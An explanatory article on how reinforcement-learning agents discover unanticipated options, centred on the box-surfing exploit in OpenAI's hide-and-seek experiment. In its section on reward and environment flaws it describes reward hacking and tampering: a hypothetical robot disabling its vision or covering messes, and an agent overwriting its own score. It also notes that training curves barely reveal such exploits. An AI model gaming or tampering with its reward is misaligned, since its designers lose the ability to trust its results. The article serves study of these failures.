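# How reinforcement-learning agents find options their designers did not expect, sometimes late in training

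## What it means for an agent to discover an option

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it takes actions that lead to high scores more often. After long training, agents sometimes begin to do something that had been possible all along but that they had not acted on before and their designers had not anticipated. The best-known case is box surfing, in which agents in OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment moved around while standing on a box. Such events are hard to describe exactly, because "new" and "unexpected" can each mean more than one thing.

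### Learning by trial and error

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, explains reinforcement learning with the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to a goal such as the sink, and negative reward for failures such as breaking it.

The environment is everything the robot acts on: the counter, the mug, the sink and, if training happens in simulation, the simulator's code, including its bugs. At each step the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a small movement of one joint. In Murphy's (2024) general description of this loop in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent updates an internal state from each observation and passes that state to its policy, the rule that selects the next action. The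 policy is now usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An episode is one complete attempt, which starts with the mug on the counter and ends with it in the sink or broken on the floor. People who train language models usually call an episode a "rollout".

Reward arrives step by step, but what the agent has to maximise is the total. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define the true quantity behind that estimate, the value of a situation s under a policy π, as

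V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives at the third step contributes 8.1. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value first among practical pitfalls. For example, moving the mug away from the sink to get round a stack of plates loses reward now, but the new position may have a higher value.

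Some agents also learn a world model, which explicitly predicts what the environment will do next, and can plan with it. Many agents have no world model. A robot without one has probabilities for its actions and an estimate of how well things are going, but it cannot work out what would happen if it threw the mug, so it has to throw the mug to find out. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict, often through random variation.

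### Why an untried action teaches nothing

Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the basic one, REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. The algorithm runs the current policy through a whole episode and records every situation s and action a. For each step t it then computes the return G, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onward. Finally it shifts the network's parameters θ:

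θ ← θ + α · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · (Gₜ − V(sₜ))

The term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable in that situation, and α sets the step size. The difference between return and value, G − V, is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that a positive return can therefore make an action less probable. If the value function predicted 8 and the robot earned 5, the advantage is −3, so the action becomes less probable.

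The sum includes only actions the agent took. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* compares the procedure to learning from labelled examples in which the labels are the agent's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out. An action the agent never takes therefore supplies no label.

*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control* (2021) describes a simple variant in which the agent keeps a numerical preference for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities. A result above the baseline raises the preference for the chosen action and lowers the others. Suppose the robot grasps the mug by its handle with probability 60%, pushes it with probability 39%, and drags it along with a dishcloth with probability 1%. It grasps the handle and earns 3 points more than the baseline. With a step size α of 0.1, one update changes the probabilities to 65.5% for grasping,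 33.6% for pushing and 0.96% for dragging. Dragging becomes less likely although the robot has not tried it, and the update would be the same even if dragging were worth 100 points.

A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so the probability of an untried action changes as the network learns about other things. Sometimes this change happens to help, but it isn't based on any evidence about the reward the untried action would have produced.

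The policy also determines the data it will learn from next. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that how often an action appears in this data depends on the probability the policy already gives it. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching material, explains that the method explores only by sampling from its latest policy, which typically becomes less random as training favours rewards already found. The page adds that the policy may therefore get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves it even though a better policy exists elsewhere. From this mechanism alone, we would expect an agent to make its discoveries early, which makes late discoveries puzzling.

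### Affordances and options

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether helpful or harmful. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he insists that an affordance is relative to the animal (a ledge that an adult can sit on may be too high for a child) and exists whether or not the animal perceives it. He adds that the environment may offer many things that no species has yet used.

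For a learning program, an affordance is likewise something the environment lets that particular agent do, whether or not the agent or its designers know about it. Gibson's further claim, that animals perceive affordances directly in the light that reaches them, does not carry over, because an agent that learns by policy gradient usually has to find its affordances by chance.

An affordance is a bare possibility, such as the mug's being draggable. To use it, the agent needs a course of action, and for this Sutton and colleagues supply a formal definition. An option has three components:

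- a start set I, the situations in which the option is available;
- a policy π, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a stopping rule β, which gives for each situation the probability that the option ends there.

Opening a door is an example of an option. The start set contains the situations in which a door is present, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. A single action is also an option, one that always lasts one step. Two options in sequence make a new option if the first can end in a situation where the second can start. A surprising trick is often a sequence of ordinary options.

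Sutton and colleagues intended options as components that a designer could give an agent or that an agent could learn. Most agents have no such components. Their policy picks one small action at a time, and "option" is an observer's description of a coherent stretch of behaviour. When researchers report that an agent has discovered an option, they usually mean that it has begun to produce a particular stretch of behaviour regularly. The network may or may not represent that behaviour as a unit.

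### Permitted, represented, anticipated

We need to distinguish three sets of options. The permitted options are those the agent can carry out in its environment. A rule against an option removes it from this set only if something enforces the rule. The represented options are those that the agent's policy or estimates give real weight. The anticipated options are those the designers foresaw.

A park can illustrate the combinations. The environment is the park as it stands, the agent is a walker who wants to leave, and the designer is the landscape architect.

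| Permitted | Represented | Anticipated | The walker's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Taking the paved path to the main gate |
| yes | yes | no | Cutting across the lawn, where a track soon appears |
| yes | no | yes | Leaving by a side gate that the architect placed behind a hedge and the walker has never seen |
| yes | no | no | Squeezing through a gap in the fence that nobody has noticed |
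| no | yes | yes | Leaving by the north gate, which both count on and which has rusted shut |
| no | yes | no | Walking through a closed glass door that looks like an open doorway |
| no | no | yes | Crossing a footbridge that is on the architect's plan, that the builders left out and that the walker has never heard of |

The glass door is Gibson's own example of a misperceived affordance. It shows that an agent can give weight to actions it cannot take, as well as overlook available ones.

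An agent discovers an option when it begins to represent an option that its environment already permitted. Most of what agents learn would not surprise their designers, but sometimes an agent finds an option that is new to the designers too.

So "unexpected" can mean that the designers did not foresee the option, that it was absent from the agent's behaviour, or both. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind describes the 40-day training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It discovered the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over many generations, and later replaced some of them with its own. All of these sequences were new to the program, but only its own were new to Go players. An option can also surprise the designers without being new to the agent's behaviour.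 If a faulty sensor credited the mug robot whenever its arm blocked the camera, the robot might collect that reward in its first episode without any change in its behaviour, which would surprise everyone who built it.

Two of the sets are harder to define than they look in the table. A policy network typically gives every action some probability above zero, so someone has to choose the threshold for "real weight". The evidence for what designers anticipated is mostly their own later testimony. Of the 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way*, 16 are newly documented recollections by the scientists involved. These recollections are good evidence that the scientists were surprised, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted what happened.

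### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment

An exploit is an option that earns reward through a flaw or an oversight. Sometimes the flaw is in the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes. It could earn that reward by disabling its vision or covering the messes with something opaque. The office works as it should, but the reward depends on what the robot sees instead of whether the office is clean.

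In other cases the scoring rule is sound but the environment is flawed. Suppose a simulator's collision code misses fast-moving objects, so a mug slammed downward passes through the counter and lands in the sink below. The mug ends up where the designers wanted it, but they did not intend the counter to let it through. Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction, grouping anecdotes about agents that game a training signal separately from those about agents that break the intended constraints of their environment.

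*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) puts the distinction in mathematical form. It defines an environment as a set of situations and actions, with rules for how one situation leads to another, and leaves the reward unspecified so that different reward functions can be used in the same environment. It defines reward hacking as the case where optimising a proxy, the reward the designers wrote down, leads to poor performance on the true reward, the one they had in mind. A pair of reward functions is "hackable" if the proxy ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks the two in the opposite order.

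Their example is a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true scores are 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it takes some checking to find out when.

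In practice, reward flaws and environment flaws overlap. A reward has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a piece of code, and Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent with a broad enough range of actions can interfere with that sensor or code. A program that overwrites its own score has exploited both the reward and the environment. Skalse and colleagues find a related distinction, between tampering with the reward process and merely gaming it, "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering whose effects show up in the state of the environment. Similarly, the designers could deal with the mug that falls through the counter by repairing the collision code or by deducting points for mugs that pass through solid objects. Whether the exploit is called an environment flaw or a reward flaw may reflect little more than which repair they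 preferred.

The training algorithm does not distinguish bugs from intended features of the environment. Amodei and colleagues write that, to the agent, a bug is ["simply how the environment works"](#). The update rule raises the probability of any action that led to more reward than expected.

### Late in training, and search of another kind

Whether a discovery is "late" depends on the training run. A trick that appears after 50 million steps is late if the rest of the agent's behaviour had settled by step 10 million, but early if the run continues to a billion. Researchers who stopped at 40 million steps would have missed the trick and might have concluded that the environment was sound. Lateness can be measured by an exploit's onset, the training step at which it reaches a stated share of episodes, such as half. Onset marks when the exploit became common, and it may have first occurred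 much earlier.

Several famous stories of this kind do not come from reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues mention a genetic algorithm that was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Such evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one as a whole, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. It needs no value function and gives no credit to single actions. The circuit had no policy in the sense above, and it did not improve while it ran. The distinction is less clear when the search evolves a policy, and Murphy covers gradient-free policy optimisation in his chapter on policy-based reinforcement learning.

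Both methods nevertheless find options by trial and selection, so neither can select an option it has not tried. A design that no alteration produces cannot enter the next generation, and an action's reward cannot raise its probability if the policy never samples that action.

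## Box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

Box surfing appeared in an experiment described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other to see whether competition alone would lead the agents to use objects as tools. An autocurriculum, a term they took from researchers at DeepMind, is a sequence of new problems that competing agents create for one another by improving. If the hiders learn to hide better, for example, the seekers face a harder task even though the rules stay the same.

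### The rules

The game takes place in a square arena inside MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how bodies move and collide. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. The program also randomly places walls and rooms that agents can't move.

The agents are spheres. They have three kinds of action, which they can combine at every step:

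- move, which applies a horizontal force to the agent's own body and can also turn it;
- grab, which binds the agent to the nearest object for as long as the action stays on;
- lock, which fixes an object in place until a member of the same team unlocks it.

An agent can grab or lock only what is close by and in front of it. It has no jump action, so it "jumps" over a wall by moving up a ramp and off the top. Each agent receives the positions and velocities of whatever it has a clear view of in a 135-degree cone ahead, and 30 range sensors measure the distance to its surroundings in every direction.

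An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. After that, the hiders get +1 and the seekers −1 for each step on which all the hiders are out of sight. If any seeker can see any hider, the hiders get −1 and the seekers +1. Hiders who stay out of sight for 100 of the 144 scored steps finish with 56 points, and the seekers with −56. An agent that strays too far outside the arena receives −10, and agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

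Baker and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. In their main experiments, a single policy network controlled every agent on both teams, although each agent acted on its own observations. The network thus always played against opponents as good as itself.

### Six stages in nearly 500 million games

Baker and colleagues divide the training into six stages and give episode counts for the second to the fifth. The count for the sixth comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, an article based on interviews with the team.

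| Stage | What the agents begin to do | Total episodes by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase and hiders flee | from early on |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and go over the wall | about 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | about 110 million |
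| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | 458 million |

These are round figures. Quanta Magazine reports that surfing appeared after almost 390 million games, and Baker and colleagues write elsewhere that their default model took 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence. Whichever numbers we use, ramp defence followed ramp use fairly quickly, and then some 250 to 280 million games passed without a new strategy, about twice as many as all the earlier stages had needed together. The hiders took another 70 or 80 million games to counter surfing.

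The wait looks less extreme when measured in hours. The default model reached ramp defence after 34 hours of training, and at that pace the 380-millionth game came after about four days. Bowen Baker, the project's lead researcher, said in a September 2019 news article (Benson, *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*) that the whole run of nearly 500 million games took under five days, with around 4,000 games going on in parallel. If the team had stopped training after three days, it would have reported only four stages.

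Such counts also depend heavily on what the agents start with. OpenAI's agents began with random networks. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated the game one-against-one with pretrained agents, which were using ramps by their tenth round, at five games per round.

### How a seeker surfs

Baker and colleagues illustrate the trick with snapshots from one episode. During the preparation phase a single hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker, once it can move, does the following:

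1. It grabs a square box that the hider has left unlocked and drags it next to one of the locked ramps.
2. It drives up the ramp and onto the top of the box.
3. It grabs the box it is standing on.
4. It applies its ordinary move action, and the box slides across the floor with the seeker on top.
5. At the edge of the fort it drops off the box and lands inside.

Quanta Magazine notes that the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp. Locking the ramp stops the seekers from moving it to the fort, but they can still climb it where it stands. The seeker therefore brings a box to the ramp and uses the ramp to climb onto the box.

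Steps 3 and 4 depend on how the simulator handles grabbing and moving. While a grab is on, the simulator holds the agent and the box together as if someone had welded them, in the relative position they had when the grab began. If the agent has mass m and the box has mass M, a force F on the agent accelerates the pair by

a = F / (m + M)

if we ignore friction. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the agent is beside the box or on top of it. An agent on the floor that grabs a box and moves will drag the box along. An agent on the box that does the same will also drag the box along, and will travel with it.

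A real person could not do this. Someone who stands on a cart and pulls at its front rail goes nowhere, because their feet push the cart backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. To start moving, they need to push against something outside the cart, such as the ground. The agents can do it because their move action applies a force to their bodies without their pushing against anything, and, as Baker and colleagues explain, it does so whether or not they are on the ground.

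Box surfing takes time, but it can still raise the seekers' reward. A seeker loses a point on every step in which it sees nobody, and a seeker locked out of a good fort loses those points anyway. If fetching the box, climbing up and riding over takes 60 of the 144 scored steps, and the seeker then has a hider in view for the other 84, its team finishes with +24 instead of −144. According to Quanta Magazine, a seeker on a box can also look over walls while it moves, so it may start scoring before it arrives.

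### Deliberate parts, unforeseen combination

The designers deliberately included almost everything that surfing requires, but for other purposes. Movable boxes and a grab action let the hiders build forts. Locks hold the forts in place, and the seekers cannot dismantle them because only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Ramps give the seekers a way in. The agents are spheres without legs, so applying force directly to their bodies is a simple way to move them.

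The force also works when an agent is off the ground, and this is the only ingredient of box surfing that the designers probably did not choose deliberately. It follows from their decision to move agents by pushing them directly, but they could have made that decision without considering an agent standing on something it had grabbed. The team's surprise suggests that this is roughly what happened.

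In the previous section's terms, surfing was permitted from the first episode, but it was neither represented nor anticipated. It is also a clear example of an option made by joining ordinary ones. An agent can drag a box to a ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and then ride the box, because each option can end where the next can start. By the end of the third stage, the network had learned to drag boxes as a hider and climb ramps as a seeker. Only the ride was new, and it uses the same two actions as dragging.

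Box surfing also depended on the hiders' earlier choices. According to Quanta Magazine, some hiders brought the ramps inside their fort. If hiders had always done this with both ramps, the seekers would have had nothing to climb. Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena defeated the seekers' existing strategy just as well, but it left the ramps where seekers could still climb them.

### What the designers expected

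Baker and colleagues write that they had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and that the two later strategies surprised them. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, that none of the first four stages surprised them, and that after ramp defence they suspected no new strategies would emerge. Baker told Benson, ["We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge."](#) In its announcement, OpenAI refers to strategies ["some of which we did not know our environment supported"](#).

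Testimony given after the event is limited evidence, but it does establish that the people who built the environment were wrong about what was possible in it, even though they knew its action rules and had watched agents play over a hundred million games.

Baker and colleagues write that this environment allows only a bounded space of strategies and that agents will probably not get beyond the six stages. They may well be right, since hiders who lock every ramp and box leave the seekers very little to use. But the ramp defence must have looked equally final. Baker and colleagues describe it as "seemingly" removing the seekers' only tool, yet the seekers defeated it with another tool that had been in the arena from the start.

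### How visible the change was

The published training curves show no sharp jump at 380 million episodes, even though surfing took that long to appear.

Baker and colleagues plot three independent training runs and their average. For each run, they track how far boxes and ramps move during the preparation phase and during the game, and how many are locked at the end. Some stages are easy to recognise in these measures. When the hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock far more boxes during the preparation phase, and when the seekers start using ramps, the ramps travel further after that phase. Box surfing appears as a "slight increase" in box movement during the main part of the game. This measure detects surfing poorly because it records the largest movement of any box, but not the direction or whether a seeker was on top.

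The reward is also a poor guide to whether the agents are still learning. The hiders' gain is always the seekers' loss, so the reward stays flat both when the two teams improve at the same rate and when they have stopped learning. Baker and colleagues add in a footnote that a new skill may not move the reward in the expected direction. The hiders' reward continues to fall after they have learned to defend against surfing. They think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time before they have locked all the boxes. Larger teams share the work, and in the preparation phase teams of two lock 25% more boxes than a single hider, while teams of three lock 36% more.

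Rating systems like those used for chess players would show whether the current policy beats its predecessors, but not whether it wins through a new trick or better execution of an old one. In practice somebody has to watch the games to tell, and Baker and colleagues expect even that to become unworkable as environments grow.

The experiment provides good evidence that box surfing came late in training, but only weak evidence that it came abruptly. The published statistics don't include a count of the episodes in which a seeker surfed, so we cannot tell when surfing began. The figure of 380 million episodes marks roughly where a new stage begins. Seekers may have surfed occasionally for tens of millions of episodes before that, or hardly at all.

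Better evidence that box surfing was not a chance result comes from a variant in which each agent had its own policy parameters. Training again passed through all six stages, although it took more episodes.

### Clever strategy or faulty simulator

Baker and colleagues present box surfing as the fifth of six emergent strategies in their main results, as part of their evidence that competition produces increasingly sophisticated tool use. In their closing discussion, it is also their first example of agents "exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and they want future research to find ways to generate environments without such "unwanted behaviors".

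OpenAI's publicity also presented breaking the simulation as an achievement. Its launch message on Twitter, reproduced by the technology news site The Sociable, presents the six strategies as a progression that culminates in agents "using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics".

Dharna and colleagues classify box surfing as an exploited weakness of the environment and call it the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. They also report that the designers had hoped for inventive strategies that a human player might try, without help from faulty physics. But the explanation they quote from OpenAI attributes surfing to the agents' actuation mechanism, the rule that turns a move action into a force, which is separate from the physics engine. MuJoCo received a force on a body welded to a box and, as far as anyone has reported, computed the consequences correctly. The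 force itself was unrealistic, and the game's designers had specified it. Elsewhere in the project the agents did exploit errors in how MuJoCo handles contact between objects, but surfing did not depend on them.

Whether box surfing was a flaw depends on what the environment was for. As a game of hide-and-seek, the environment worked. The seekers were supposed to find the hiders and did, so the reward measured what it was meant to measure. Surfing was also a fair strategy within the game, since it took preparation and time, and the hiders eventually learned to counter it.

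OpenAI's researchers wanted evidence that competition in a physically realistic world leads to skills that matter to humans. By that standard, the first four stages count for more than the fifth, box surfing. People build barricades and use ramps to climb over them, and a robot could in principle do the same, but no robot could propel a box by standing on it and pushing itself forwards. Quanta Magazine writes that the researchers took the unexpected behaviours as proof that their system can discover tasks beyond what anyone expected "in a setting with real-world rules", but surfing doesn't follow real-world rules. It is good evidence that the agents could find and combine whatever the environment permitted, but it gives little reason to think that what they find will work anywhere else.

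Surfing is thus an exploit, since it relies on an oversight about where the force would apply, and a clever strategy as well.

### The sceptics

Danny Lange, a vice president at the video game company Unity Technologies who was not involved in the experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' tool use was impressive. He wondered whether such systems might one day invent a ladder.

Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, was less impressed. Programs trained by similar methods had already found new strategies against expert players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, so he thought it was nice to know that the same thing could happen in hide-and-seek but hardly a surprise. He also saw no groundbreaking methods. He was right about that, and the team had never claimed otherwise. OpenAI states that it reused the training infrastructure and algorithms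 of its Dota program, and Baker and colleagues present the use of standard algorithms as part of the point.

Igor Mordatch, a co-author, replied that hide-and-seek was different because the agents had room to grow, and had taught themselves to make their own tools instead of just learning to win. This overstates what they did, because although the agents built forts, they were given the ramps and boxes and only found uses for them. Mordatch has a better argument in how the agents were rewarded. In most earlier work on tools, researchers rewarded tool use directly, whereas these agents learned it because it helped their team to see or to avoid being seen.

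Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether the work was trying to imitate evolution, which can fit a creature to one particular niche, or the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve problems on the spot that they have never met before. In reply, Baker did not claim that the game was a reliable model of evolution, and he considered the agents "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

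Follow-up tests by Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents had mostly learned skills specific to hide-and-seek. The researchers gave the trained network five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and let it continue learning. On three of the tasks, it did slightly better than both a network that started from scratch and one previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. On a task that required building a shelter around a cylinder, it reached the same final score as the network that started from scratch but learned a little more slowly, even though it had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. On tasks that involved handling objects, a network taken from the first of the six stages, before any tool use, did about as well as networks from later stages.

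## What decided how far the hide-and-seek agents got

The agents reached all six stages in only some versions of hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues varied how much experience the agents learned from at a time, what information the value function received and how much the arena changed between games. They also rewarded some agents for novelty instead of for hiding and seeking. These comparisons show some of what the agents' discoveries depended on, although most provide little direct evidence about box surfing.

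### Batch size

The training algorithm collects a batch of experience, then updates the policy based on the whole batch. Baker and colleagues' default batch had 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive steps, or 640,000 steps, about as many as in 670 complete two-against-two games. With this setting, the agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, the fourth stage. The network had 1.6 million parameters, which was small even for 2019.

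The 132.3 million and the 110 million in the description of the stages may differ because they come from different runs, or because they use different criteria for when a stage has begun. Either way, the gap suggests that all of these counts are approximate.

Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks hardly changed the number of episodes the agents needed, but training took more hours because it required twice as many updates for the same amount of experience. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents never reached ramp defence.

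The small-batch agents probably found good moves, but noise in the next few updates undid what they had learned from them. Suppose that one chunk in 10,000 shows a hider saving its fort by dragging a ramp away. A batch of 64,000 contains about six such chunks, and a batch of 8,000 contains fewer than one on average, but over a whole training run agents would see the same number with either batch size. Smaller batches do make each update noisier, because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. An update from 8,000 chunks has nearly three times as much random error as one from 64,000.

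Baker and colleagues write that these runs never converged. OpenAI's announcement says only that they did not reach the fourth stage "in the allotted number of episodes". This wording is safer because, when a run ends without a discovery, there is no way to tell from that run whether the agents would have found the strategy later.

Researchers can now train agents for many more games. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues rebuilt the hide-and-seek environment in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (2023) so that a single graphics processor simulates over 1.9 million steps per second, compared with an average of about 260,000 in OpenAI's default run. At the newer speed, the 380 million games that preceded box surfing would take a little over 13 hours to simulate, plus the time the agents need to choose actions and learn from them.

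### What the value function could see

The hide-and-seek agents choose their actions from a limited view of the arena. During training, the value function, which estimates each agent's future reward, received the full state, including what that agent couldn't see. This is legitimate because the value function only helps to compute the advantage that guides each update, so the agents can play without it after training.

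Baker and colleagues also trained agents with a value function that used only what the agent could see. With the same amount of computation, these agents did not progress beyond ramp use, the third stage.

A value function restricted to what the agent can see can slow learning. For example, a hider facing a wall inside its fort cannot see whether a teammate has locked the ramps outside. If the ramps are locked, the hiders will gain 100 points over the rest of the episode, and if the ramps are free, they will lose 40. If both situations are equally common, the hider's best estimate is the average, 30. The actual result will then be 70 points better or worse than expected, and everything the hider did in the meantime will get the credit or blame for that difference. A value function with the full state would have predicted 100 or −40 as appropriate, leaving only the effect of the hider's own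 actions to be credited or blamed.

These errors average out over enough games, so agents with a restricted value function could still learn ramp defence. But the errors make the useful signal harder to pick out from the noise, as a small batch does. This fits the qualification that the full state was needed at the given scale. With a larger batch or a longer run, agents trained with the restricted value function might have progressed further.

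We would also expect hidden information to matter most for skills like ramp defence. A hider moves a ramp to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase but benefits much later, when the ramp is out of sight and a seeker elsewhere fails to find it.

### Variety in the arena

Random walls made a larger difference to the number of stages. Baker and colleagues report that agents went through all six stages when the program generated walls at random. Without these walls, they got through four stages in one version of the game and only two in others. In some of the less varied environments, hiders used the simpler strategy of running away with boxes as movable shields instead of building forts.

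This is the one comparison that extends as far as surfing, and there are at least two ways to explain it.

Varying the arena makes simple habits unreliable. In an arena that hardly changes, hiders can learn a routine that works nearly every time, which leaves them little to improve. A routine that depends on one layout often fails when the walls move from game to game. Variety also produces easy versions of hard problems. Surfing requires a seeker to bring a loose box to a ramp, and in some random arenas a box starts right next to one, so the seeker can learn the end of the sequence before it learns the setup.

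The other explanation is that hiders use the walls as building material. A hider in a room only needs to block the doorway, while a hider in an open arena has to enclose itself with boxes. Seekers have no reason to climb until hiders build forts, and hiders have no reason to lock the ramps until seekers start climbing. Removing the walls takes away both the variety and the building material, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

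Smaller design choices mattered as well. Baker and colleagues found that agents could need drastically more experience if the minimum number of elongated boxes, which make good barricades, was changed, or if each agent had its own lock instead of one that the whole team could open. To predict whether agents would find a certain strategy within a certain number of games, a designer would have had to anticipate the large effects of these seemingly minor details.

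The tests of batch size and of the value function measured how quickly agents reached ramp defence, or whether they reached it at all. That is a sensible measure for researchers who have to run many experiments, but the long wait for surfing came after ramp defence. A larger batch might have shortened that wait, or it might have made no difference if the real obstacle was that seekers were hardly ever on top of a box with the grab action on. Agents that never reach ramp defence are unlikely to surf, because they have no locked ramps to get around. Beyond that, we can't tell from these tests why surfing took so long.

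### Rewarding novelty instead

If agents fail to find things because they never try them, an obvious remedy is to reward them for trying new things. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation, since the reward depends on the agent's own experience instead of success at a task. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with one of the simplest versions, count-based exploration. The program counts how often the agent has visited each state and pays more for rare ones. In a common form, the bonus for reaching state s is

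β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits so far and β sets the size of the bonus. A first visit earns β, and the hundredth earns a tenth of that.

A designer has to decide what counts as a state. In the simplest version, the state contained only the boxes' positions on the floor, so an agent could earn a bonus only by getting boxes to unusual places. These agents moved themselves and the boxes further than any others in the comparison, including the hide-and-seek agents. Baker and colleagues then added the boxes' rotation and velocity to the state, and finally used everything the hide-and-seek agents observe. The agents moved less after each change, and box movement fell especially sharply.

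If the arena is divided into 100 squares, one box has 100 possible positions and three boxes have a million combinations. If the program also distinguishes eight orientations and ten speeds for each box, the total rises to about 500 billion. Almost all of the 240 combinations an agent visits per episode will therefore be new. The agent can collect the bonus by nudging a box or turning it slightly, so it has little reason to carry the box across the arena.

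Baker and colleagues conclude that in a complex environment someone has to choose by hand which dimensions are worth exploring, which they consider a severe limitation. This would be particularly difficult for an option like surfing, because the count would have to include something like the agent's height above the floor while a box moves beneath it. A designer who had not thought of surfing would have no reason to include that.

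The researchers also tried random network distillation, which avoids explicit counts. A fixed network with random parameters turns each observation into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. With the full set of observations, this method did slightly better than counting.

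The comparison favours counting in one respect. Baker and colleagues started agents and objects in one quarter of the arena, because with random starting positions the agents would have met many new states without doing anything. But measuring distance moved is unfair to both methods, since it is a poor guide to whether the movement was useful. A hider that pushes two boxes into a doorway and locks them has moved them only a short way. OpenAI relies on watching the agents to judge the quality of their behaviour. Those trained for novelty moved objects about without apparent direction, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. This is a fair observation, but the hide-and-seek reward also encourages building shelters.

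Competition gave the agents a reason to prefer some new situations over others, which the novelty bonus did not. A seeker on top of a moving box is in an unusual state, and it can also see over the wall. But competition rewards novelty only when it helps an agent win, so it does not reward the early steps of a trick that does not yet work.

### Whether the skills carried over

The transfer tests ask what the agents had acquired by the end of all this. The five tasks were:

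- counting objects that move out of sight to the left or right while the agent stays in one place;
- finding a hidden box, locking it and returning to the starting point;
- locking four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover, with ramps to get from room to room;
- placing boxes on marked sites;
- building a shelter around a cylinder.

The hide-and-seek network had a slight lead on three tasks, the two locking tasks and the marked sites. On the counting task, it did slightly worse than the network trained with count-based exploration.

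Baker and colleagues suspect that the gains came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving the scene, such as where things are. They suspect that the shelter task, where the network's earlier experience gave it no advantage, would have required it to reuse a skill. OpenAI describes precise box-moving as a "latent skill" that the agents clearly have in the game but cannot use elsewhere with only a little further training. It attributes this to the network's skills being entangled with one another and with the situations in which it learned them. Igor Mordatch told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour looked humanlike but that the organisation of knowledge behind it might not be.

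An agent can discover an option without learning to use it in other situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned to build barricades at certain moments of one game, whereas we expect a person who works out how to build a barricade to be able to build one around something else. Knowing which strategies an agent uses in training is therefore not enough to predict what it will do with the same objects under a different reward.

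### Other surprises

Box surfing was not the only unexpected behaviour. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three others that OpenAI presented alongside it.

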